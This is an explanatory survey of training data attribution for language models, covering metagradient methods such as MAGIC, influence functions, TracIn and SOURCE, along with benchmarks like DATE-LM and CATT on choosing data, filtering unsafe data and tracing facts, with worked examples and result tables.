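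The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes many examples at a time. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 five times on each of 100 subsets of a small set of Wikipedia text, for a total of 500 models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the random variation instead of averaging it out. It fixes the starting values, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the same data always produces the same model. MAGIC therefore predicts how this particular model would have turned out without certain examples, whereas the usual methods predict the average behavior of newly trained models. Someone who wants the average can repeat the calculation with several random seeds.

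### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC gives every training example a weight, where 1 means the example counts normally and 0 means it is absent. If the randomness in training is fixed, the model's final output depends only on these weights. The metagradient is the rate at which the output changes with each weight, computed through the whole training run.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. Training takes two steps, one on example A and one on example B. A pulls θ towards 2 and B pulls it towards 4, and each step covers half the distance, multiplied by the example's weight:

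θ₁ = 0 + 0.5 × w(A) × (2 − 0)

θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5 × w(B) × (4 − θ₁)

With both weights at 1, θ₁ is 1 and the final output θ₂ is 2.5. The metagradient comes from working backwards:

1. In the second step, the output changes with w(B) at a rate of 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5.
2. The output changes with θ₁ at a rate of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second step undoes half of any earlier change.
3. In the first step, θ₁ changes with w(A) at a rate of 1, so the output changes with w(A) at a rate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

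To predict the output without some of the examples, MAGIC subtracts their entries in the metagradient from the original output. It predicts 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 without A and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 without B, and both predictions are exactly right. One metagradient is enough for every possible subset, since each new prediction only requires another sum.

### Replaying the run

The backward calculation needs θ₁ when it reaches the second step. For a real model, it needs the state after every step, which includes the parameters and the running averages kept by the optimiser. With Adam and four bytes per number, one state of a model with two billion parameters takes about 24 gigabytes, so storing every state from a 1,000-step run would take about 24 terabytes.

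Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoid this with an algorithm called REPLAY. Because training is deterministic, the algorithm can recreate any state by running training again from an earlier one:

1. Train the model, but save only the state at the start of each of k segments.
2. Go to the last segment and run it again, dividing it into k shorter segments in the same way. Repeat until all the states of a segment fit in memory.
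3. Work backwards through that segment, delete its states, and move on to the one before it.

An exact result for a run of T steps requires running the training 1 + log_k(T) times, and the number of stored states grows as k × log_k(T). With k = 32, a run of 1,024 steps needs roughly 64 stored states instead of 1,024, and about three times the usual training.

An exact metagradient can still be useless if the training procedure isn't smooth enough for it to be informative. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often gives infinite values, because a tiny change in an example's weight can change the metagradient drastically. Making training smooth enough may require small changes, such as adding a constant inside the square root in Adam's update. Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there,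 but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those early steps.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on two language models and an image classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each and predicted its loss on 50 other passages. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 270,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

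With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, where the existing methods did no better than guessing, and 0.96 for the image classifier, where the best existing method reached 0.25. MAGIC also came close to 1 on GPT-2, while TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4 in all three settings. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, which a high LDS doesn't require, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

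The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over training runs, but the test used one fixed run, and their formulas don't account for the peculiarities of that run.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, with a visible decline by 20%. This is because the output is a curved function of the weights, and the metagradient describes only its slope at the point where all the weights are 1. In the two-step example, B adds 1.5 to the output when A is present and 2 when A is absent, so the slope for one weight depends on the other. If both are removed, θ stays at 0, but MAGIC predicts 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that MAGIC is close to the best possible method that adds up individual scores.

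Curvature varies between settings. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC's LDS on an image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share of removed data rose from 1% to 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both percentages, perhaps because fine-tuning changes a model less than training from scratch does.

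### The price of each query

MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for every query, and each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a large model, a single query would therefore take several times the computation used in pretraining. On the image classifier, one query took 15 minutes on a single A100 chip, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, so 1,000 queries would take them very roughly 5 to 25 hours, compared with 250 hours for MAGIC.

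Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their attribution scores. For example, if separate replays would give two training examples the scores (2, 0) for query 1 and (1, 1) for query 2, one combined replay returns (3, 1).

This sum, (3, 1), doesn't show how much of each score belongs to each query. An extra forward pass through training gives the dot product of each query's unknown scores with the sum. If the true scores are (2, 0) and (1, 1), the dot products are 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing them by 3² + 1² = 10 gives each query's share of the sum, so the estimates are 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6) and 0.4 × (3, 1) = (1.2, 0.4). Replaying training with other combinations of the queries brings the estimates closer to the true scores.

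The best combinations depend on the purpose. One version of the method, MAGE, is designed to minimize total squared error, so queries with large scores dominate. The other, SPELL, is designed to weight all queries equally, as the average LDS does. Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 queries to a model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories. The table shows the LDS with 1% of the data removed.

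| Method | 50 replays | 100 replays | 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | – |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.45 | – |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 | – |
| Replays for only some of the queries | 0.27 | 0.41 | – |
| MAGIC | – | – | 0.995 |

SPELL makes the best use of a limited number of replays, but with a fifth of the replays it reaches only 55% of MAGIC's score. MAGE had the lowest squared error, as intended, but ranked the effects of removals worse than random combinations did.

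### Approximating the training path

Older methods also follow the training run but approximate it. TracIn, from 2020, uses a few saved checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × query gradient · document gradient)

TracIn estimates how much each training step on the document changed the output for the query when the step was taken, but ignores how later training alters that change. In the two-step example, A moved the parameter by 1, so TracIn would give A a score of 1, although removing A changes the final output by only 0.5. Bae and colleagues call TracIn's connection to removal unclear, though it has worked well for finding mislabelled data and choosing data for fine-tuning.

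Their own method, SOURCE, does account for later training. Each later step multiplies an earlier change by 1 − learning rate × curvature, which was 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the example. To avoid computing this for every step, SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. For a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η then multiplies the document's gradient by

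(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

An influence function instead uses 1/σ, where σ is the curvature. Suppose a segment has K = 100 steps and a learning rate of η = 0.1. For a curvature of 1, both formulas give about 1. For a curvature of 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5, because training doesn't move far in such a flat direction in 100 steps. Damping the influence function has a similar effect. Adding a damping constant of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 to the curvature gives 1/0.11, or about 9.1, so the derivation also suggests how much damping to use.

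In these experiments, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn and influence functions using a single training run, on tasks that included GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. It needed only six checkpoints and about six times the computation of EK-FAC influence functions. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had two stages with different data. Influence functions can't separate such stages, which is a problem for language models that developers pretrain and then fine-tune.

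In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined where methods of this kind go wrong. They removed one example from one training step, let the rest of the run proceed as before, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. The largest avoidable error came from assuming plain gradient descent, as existing formulas do. Developers train most current models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. The table shows each formula's rank correlation with the actual effects.

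| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. Scores are therefore least reliable for examples used early in a long run. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On two small image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

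They advise developers choosing training data to use a formula that matches the optimiser, and to score each candidate by its effect a few steps ahead instead of at the end of training. In all four of their tests, this did at least as well as choosing data with scores from a complete run. The best number of steps to look ahead depends on the learning rate. For a small image classifier, it rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

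The study did not cover MAGIC. MAGIC should avoid the mismatch because it differentiates the updates the optimiser actually made, but it relies on the same first-order approximation.

### Whether influence functions predict retraining at all

All these tests treat retraining as the right answer. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions answer a different question. They divide the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

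- Retraining starts from the beginning, while an influence function describes a change near the parameters the model already has.
- Damping keeps the predicted change small.
- If training stopped early, training again with one example missing also reflects further progress on all the other examples.
- Influence functions use a first-order approximation.
- Software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

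The first three arise because the method estimates something other than the result of retraining, and only the last two are errors in the estimate itself. In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these three accounted for most of the gap. For a small transformer trained on news text, the largest part came from stopping training early.

Bae and colleagues also compared influence functions directly with retraining on five image classifiers. The correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. With the proximal Bregman response function, the more local quantity that Grosse and colleagues later used for language models, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so noise may explain part of the poor match with retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the local quantity is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled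 examples, and that it isolates the effect of an example better than retraining does when a model has not converged.

MAGIC's results fit this account. A first-order estimate can predict the result of retraining almost perfectly when only a small part of the training data is removed, as long as the estimate follows the actual training run. The usual influence functions fail at this mainly because they estimate the effect from the final parameters alone.

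### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Even an accurate prediction about removal may be of little use to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several ways of intervening on the same influential examples. They studied whether a model declines to answer when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. The experiment used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

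1. Use EK-FAC to score every fine-tuning example by its influence on declining 300 such questions.
2. Select 2.5% of the data from the top of the ranking, the supposedly helpful examples, and an equal number from the bottom, the supposedly harmful ones.
3. Delete the selected examples, count them twice, or keep their questions and rewrite the responses. The new responses either decline to answer or encourage answering.
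4. Train the model again with the same data order, and compare the result with the same changes to random examples.

Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce the expected pattern either. Rewriting them worked in both directions and had much larger effects than rewriting random examples. The largest gains were on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores, so the models had not simply become more likely to decline everything.

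Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table compares the supposedly helpful examples with random ones. Higher scores are better on all three tests. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

| Change | WildJailbreak, helpful | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, helpful | HarmBench, random | XSTest, helpful | XSTest, random |
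|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Count twice | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Counting the helpful examples twice should have strengthened refusal, but refusal dropped slightly on both tests with harmful requests. Rewriting them to refuse did strengthen refusal but halved the score on XSTest. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting influential ones, so choosing examples by influence made little difference there.

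The success of rewriting doesn't confirm the influence scores, because a rewritten response has a different gradient from the one EK-FAC scored. The scores may only identify questions on the right topic. To test this, Luo and colleagues selected examples that strongly activated an internal direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting their responses to encourage answering worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones, but rewriting them to decline had much less effect, probably because many of the original responses already declined. Influence functions therefore seem to find relevant examples whose responses leave more room for change.

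The weak effect of deletion has at least two possible explanations. EK-FAC may have ranked the examples badly, or the model may have learned the same behaviour from the remaining 97.5% of the data. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, removing data by influence did change the models, but half of the training examples were deliberately bad.

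## Data attribution methods compared on practical tasks

A more affordable test than retraining hundreds of models is whether attribution scores help with a practical job, such as choosing training data. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark of such jobs. Every test has three stages:

1. Score: the attribution method scores each training example for its influence on a small reference set that shows the behaviour of interest.
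2. Select: the benchmark picks a subset of the examples using these scores.
3. Evaluate: the benchmark trains a model on the subset, or checks how many of the right examples the method ranked highly.

The methods differ only in how they score the data. In earlier comparisons, researchers often improved their own method's selection with extra steps, such as making the subset more diverse, but didn't apply those steps to the competing methods.

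| Task | Training examples | Reference set | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection, pretraining | 1 million web passages from FineWeb | Passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word | A model with 1 billion parameters |
| Data selection, fine-tuning | 200,000 instruction examples from Tulu 3 | A few questions from the target test | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Toxicity filtering | 10,000 harmless conversations and 66 to 97 unsafe ones | 10 to 30 other unsafe conversations | Pythia-1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B |
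| Factual attribution | 5,473 facts, some of them altered | Questions that the model answers with an altered fact | The same three |

The benchmark includes EK-FAC, DataInf and plain gradient comparisons, along with two methods designed for choosing data. LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) rescales each training example's gradient as the Adam optimiser would and measures how closely its direction matches that of the reference gradient. MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) trains the model for one step on each example in a sample, measures how the loss on the reference set changes, and trains a small language model to predict this change for the rest.

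The baselines don't estimate influence. One is representation similarity, which usually compares the model's internal vectors at the last token of each text. The others are BM25 and classifiers trained to recognise educational or unsafe text.

### Choosing training data

For the pretraining test, Jiao and colleagues selected 100,000 of the million web passages and trained a model on them for another 200 steps from each of two checkpoints, at 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They then measured average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The last column gives the computation used for both scoring and training.

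| Method | Accuracy, 10,000 steps | Accuracy, 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Educational quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

Gradient similarity takes a lot of computation because it requires a forward and a backward pass on all one million passages, ten times as many as the model then trains on. Representation similarity requires only the forward pass, which takes about a third as much computation.

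The differences between methods are very small. At 30,000 steps, the best method beat random choice by 0.80 points, and four methods were within 0.13 points of one another. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the average by up to 0.1 points. The limited number of test questions adds more uncertainty. The MATES paper reports standard errors between 0.5 and 2.1 points for a similar model on the same seven tests. If these errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every model answers the same questions, but they are still not precise enough to rank the four methods in the middle.

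A single test, the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, accounted for 62% to 73% of each method's average gain at 10,000 steps. The model scored 52.0% on BoolQ with random data and between 55.6% and 57.1% with selected data.

The benchmark adds random noise to the scores to make the chosen passages more varied. Jiao and colleagues tried four noise levels for each method and reported the best result, which slightly favors the methods in the comparison with random choice. At some noise levels, attribution methods did worse than random choice.

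However, 200 steps may be too few to show the benefit of MATES, which can update its choices as the model learns. Over a much longer training run in the original experiments, MATES raised a similar model's average accuracy on nine tests from 46.4% to 47.5%.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons should give every method the same total compute, including the compute it uses for attribution. Gradient similarity used enough compute to train on the entire pool of a million passages, but the benchmark doesn't test whether that would have worked better.

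The evidence for gradient methods is even weaker in the fine-tuning test. Each method selected 10,000 instruction examples to improve Llama 3.1 8B on one of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (varied reasoning problems). RDS+ is a version of representation similarity that averages over all tokens.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
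| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |

The three random runs differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so most of these gaps mean little. But LESS did no better than random selection on any test, even though Xia and colleagues had found that training on the 5% of data chosen by LESS often beat training on all of it. The benchmark ran LESS with one saved checkpoint instead of several, which may have made its selections worse.

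Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, suggest another reason. They sorted training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target task and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples when LESS measured the similarity, but not when either of two methods that don't use gradients did. Among the closest groups, however, examples chosen by an ordinary text-embedding model gave higher accuracy than those from LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. LESS can therefore predict the loss without improving the accuracy that users care about. LESS also did best on three of five tasks with one collection of instructions, but the methods without gradients matched or beat it with another.

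### Filtering out unsafe examples

In the toxicity test, a method has to rank a small set of unsafe conversations (fewer than 100) above 10,000 harmless ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision measured at each unsafe example's position in the ranking. If the only two unsafe examples rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01 in this test.

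In a harder version, Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Developers often include such refusals in training data to make models safer. The table averages the results over three unsafe datasets. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and the other methods use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
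|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Representation similarity performed almost perfectly without the refusals, but worse than both classifiers with them. It apparently relied on the subject and style of the conversations, which the refusals share. The gradient methods also confused refusals with unsafe replies. This failure is more serious for them because training on a refusal should normally make an unsafe reply less likely, and a correct influence score would reflect that.

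The reference set also makes the task easier because it uses unsafe replies from the datasets instead of the model's own. On JailbreakBench, one of these datasets, LESS scored a perfect 1.000 for Pythia-1B with the dataset replies, but 0.002, no better than random, with the model's own unsafe replies. Jiao and colleagues attribute the low score to noisy gradients and use the dataset replies in their main results. The test therefore shows whether a method can find examples similar to a given unsafe text, but not whether it can explain what the model wrote.

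Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the models, using the version without refusals. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that GPT-4o gave the worst possible safety rating.

| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Top 30, representation similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
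| Top 30, WildGuard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Top 30, LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| All unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

LESS was much worse than representation similarity at finding the unsafe examples, but removing the examples it chose led to the lowest rate of unsafe replies among the four filtering methods for all nine combinations of model and dataset. LESS may pick the unsafe examples with the largest effect, or harmless-looking ones that also weaken the model's safety. The second possibility would explain why removing 30 examples helped more on ToxicChat than removing all 97 unsafe ones.

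Individual figures may still be unreliable, because each result averages five rounds of replies but apparently comes from only one training run. It is also hard to see why removing unsafe examples would raise the rate on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. LESS is also not the best method in every test of this kind. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) removed data and retrained OLMo 2, and found that comparing activations worked better than LESS and took less computation.

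### Tracing altered facts

In many fact-tracing tests, the correct documents share words with the question, so a method can find them by matching text. Jiao and colleagues tried to prevent this by altering half of the training examples for 20 answers, replacing each answer with the same wrong one every time. For instance, they changed "Italy" to "Canada" in some examples, including one about where the cheese caciocavallo comes from. A model trained on the altered data may then say that the chocolate maker Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. An attribution method should trace this answer to the cheese example and the others with the same swap, which share few words with the question about Ferrero.

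With the added facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer to 43.6% of the test questions, compared with 1.9% without them. The reference set contains only questions that the model answered with the altered fact all five times.

Each swap has about 60 altered examples on average, so even a perfect ranking usually can't fit them all into the top 50 that Recall@50 counts. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct example, averaged over questions. The last column shows how often the model still gave the altered answer after Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten examples for each answer and retrained it. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

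| Method | Recall@50 | Mean reciprocal rank | Altered answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |

Gradient and representation similarity score almost the same on both retrieval measures, but removing the examples they chose had different effects on Llama 3.2 1B. The rate of altered answers after removal was 10.2% for gradient similarity and 28.3% for representation similarity. On Pythia-1B, the rates were close, at 12.7% and 13.3%. A method can therefore find as many correct examples as another and still miss the ones that most affect the model's answers.

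However, the drop from 100% overstates the effect of removal. Jiao and colleagues chose questions that one model always answered with the altered fact, so a newly trained model would probably do so less often even with no examples removed. They report no control in which examples were removed at random.

On the two smaller models, gradient similarity had a clearer lead over representation similarity in Recall@50 (0.493 against 0.376 on Pythia-1B, and 0.584 against 0.552 on Llama 3.2 1B). EK-FAC takes far more computation than gradient similarity but did worse on both models (0.465 and 0.485). BM25 had the lowest recall on both, though Yu and colleagues point out that it does much better on some other fact-tracing tests.

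### How far the methods agree

Two methods can have similar task scores and still disagree about most of the training data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured agreement directly. They compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, including the altered facts from DATE-LM, and scored 1,000 random training documents for each combination. They looked at three kinds of agreement:

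- whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another
- whether their scores rank all the documents in a similar order
- whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other ranks higher

Methods from the same family generally agreed strongly about which documents are similar but only moderately in their scores. Only the two embedding models had scores that clearly agreed. Agreement between families was low on all three measures, and this pattern was stable across models. A fast substitute for a gradient method is therefore better chosen from other gradient methods than from another family.

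Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of individual examples to see where the differences came from. BM25 often matched examples by repeated phrases in the instructions, such as a template that assigns the user a persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often matched them by the structure of the answer. Some methods grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

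Methods from different families can do equally well on a task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods agree about which of two documents matters more, even if their full rankings differ. Agreement on such pairs may be enough for choosing data. The two authors present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The explanation has a mathematical problem, because a full ranking consists of such pairs. Kendall's τ, one of the reported correlations, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two methods agree on 80% of pairs, τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Pairwise prediction can look better than this only because the predictor learns a separate weight for each test example, and a negative weight reverses the order. Suppose two methods agree on 80% of pairs for one test example and on 20% for another. The average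 τ is zero, but the predictor reverses the second ranking and gets about 80% of pairs right for both. Someone choosing data with only one of the methods wouldn't know when to reverse its ranking. Pairwise prediction across families was also weak, and its accuracy exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

A simpler explanation is that most tasks depend on only a small part of the ranking. If two methods both put the same 70 unsafe examples at the top and order the other 10,000 at random, both get a perfect filtering score, even though the rank correlation between them is only about 0.02.

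Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that attribution methods often measure different kinds of influence, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. They used a simple image classifier for which they could compute influence almost exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of one more training step, and then by the effect of optimising the whole model again with slightly more weight on an example. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Measuring the effect on the raw score for a class instead of the loss also changed the ranking. They show that representation similarity also measures a kind of influence, but one that ignores the answer the training example teaches the model to give, which is consistent with its trouble with refusals.

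### Usefulness as evidence of correct attribution

Good results on these practical tasks are weak evidence that an attribution method has found what caused a model's behaviour. A quality classifier chose pretraining data at least as well as gradient methods, and WildGuard found unsafe examples more reliably, though neither examined the model being trained. The argument for practical tests is that scores unrelated to a model's training would be unlikely to help anyone improve it, which is reasonable when no other source of information could explain the success.

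Poor results are also weak evidence against a method. Matlin and colleagues point out that a model may gain little from further training on a document that already helped it learn a skill, while another document becomes useful only after the model has learned the basics. A method could therefore measure past influence perfectly and still be a bad guide to choosing new data.

The removal experiments in DATE-LM provide better evidence because they change the training data and measure the effect on the model. They also favoured gradient methods more than the retrieval and detection scores did. But removing whole documents can obscure useful information that the scores contain. Matlin and colleagues describe a study that used EK-FAC to reduce toxic output from a small language model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but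 made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text from the scores and, during training, penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

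## Tracing invented facts to the documents that taught them

BM25, a search formula based on word overlap, has outperformed influence methods on some tests of fact tracing. Akyürek and colleagues found this on FTRACE-TREX, their dataset of real facts, but not on FTRACE-SYNTH, their dataset of invented ones. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found it again in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, when they searched C4, the web corpus they had used to pretrain their model. On the altered facts in DATE-LM, by Jiao and colleagues, BM25 scored lower than almost every gradient method. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is best.

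| Test | Model | Texts to rank | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREX | mT5-base, fine-tuned | A few hundred per question | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| FTRACE-SYNTH | mT5-base, fine-tuned | A few hundred per question | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| C4 | 8 billion parameters, pretrained | 365 million | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DATE-LM | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 5,473 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

These tests differ in the model, the kind of training, the number of texts and the amount of word overlap. Any of these differences could have a large effect, and we can't tell from the tests which one determines the best method. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per question, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall on FTRACE-TREX fell sharply after the questions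 were paraphrased.

A model may also have learned a real fact before fine-tuning, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. Both the loss on that fact and its gradient are then close to zero from the start, so gradient methods have little to detect.

### Invented functions and sorting rules

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary such properties separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the training documents were the only possible source of the model's answers. The benchmark has two tasks.

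In the first, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7. Both names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The test prompts have the form "The output of f7(67) is". None of the documents contains the phrase "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100, so the model can't answer by recalling a sentence from them.

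In the second, each fact is a rule for sorting a category of objects. Suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. The test questions use a new noun, such as "valise", and combinations of properties that do not appear in the documents.

Yu and colleagues varied three things:

- the number of documents that teach each fact, from 1 to 50
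- the number of facts (25, 50 or 100)
- whether the training data for the function task also contains distractors, one for each document.

A distractor for f7 might be "The output of g7(52) is v7". It has the same form as the test prompt and contains the right answer, but it is about a different function.

The control over repetition is imperfect. With 50 facts and no distractors, training always took about 1,000 steps of ten documents, so the model saw each fact about 200 times. It therefore made about 200 passes over each document when there was one document per fact, but only about four when there were 50.

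### How repetition and distractors affect the methods

The measure is Recall@N, where N is the number of documents that teach the fact. Random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The results cover 50 facts. They are averaged over several training runs, except for the BM25 results, which do not depend on the model.

| Method | Functions, N = 1 | Functions, N = 10 | Functions, N = 50 | With distractors, N = 1 | With distractors, N = 50 | Sorting rules, N = 50 |
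|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

BM25 does well because the documents and the questions share rare words. Every document about f7 contains the token "f7", which appears in no document about another function. Each sorting rule likewise has its own set of property words. CATT therefore doesn't test whether BM25 would find a fact when the documents and the question word it differently, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

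Much of TRAK's decline comes from compression. Standard TRAK reduces each gradient from about 130 million numbers to 4,000. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers instead, recall at 50 documents rose from 0.07 to 0.51, but the change did not help with distractors.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than repetition or distractors. This holds for most methods, but with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

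### Why the right documents score so low

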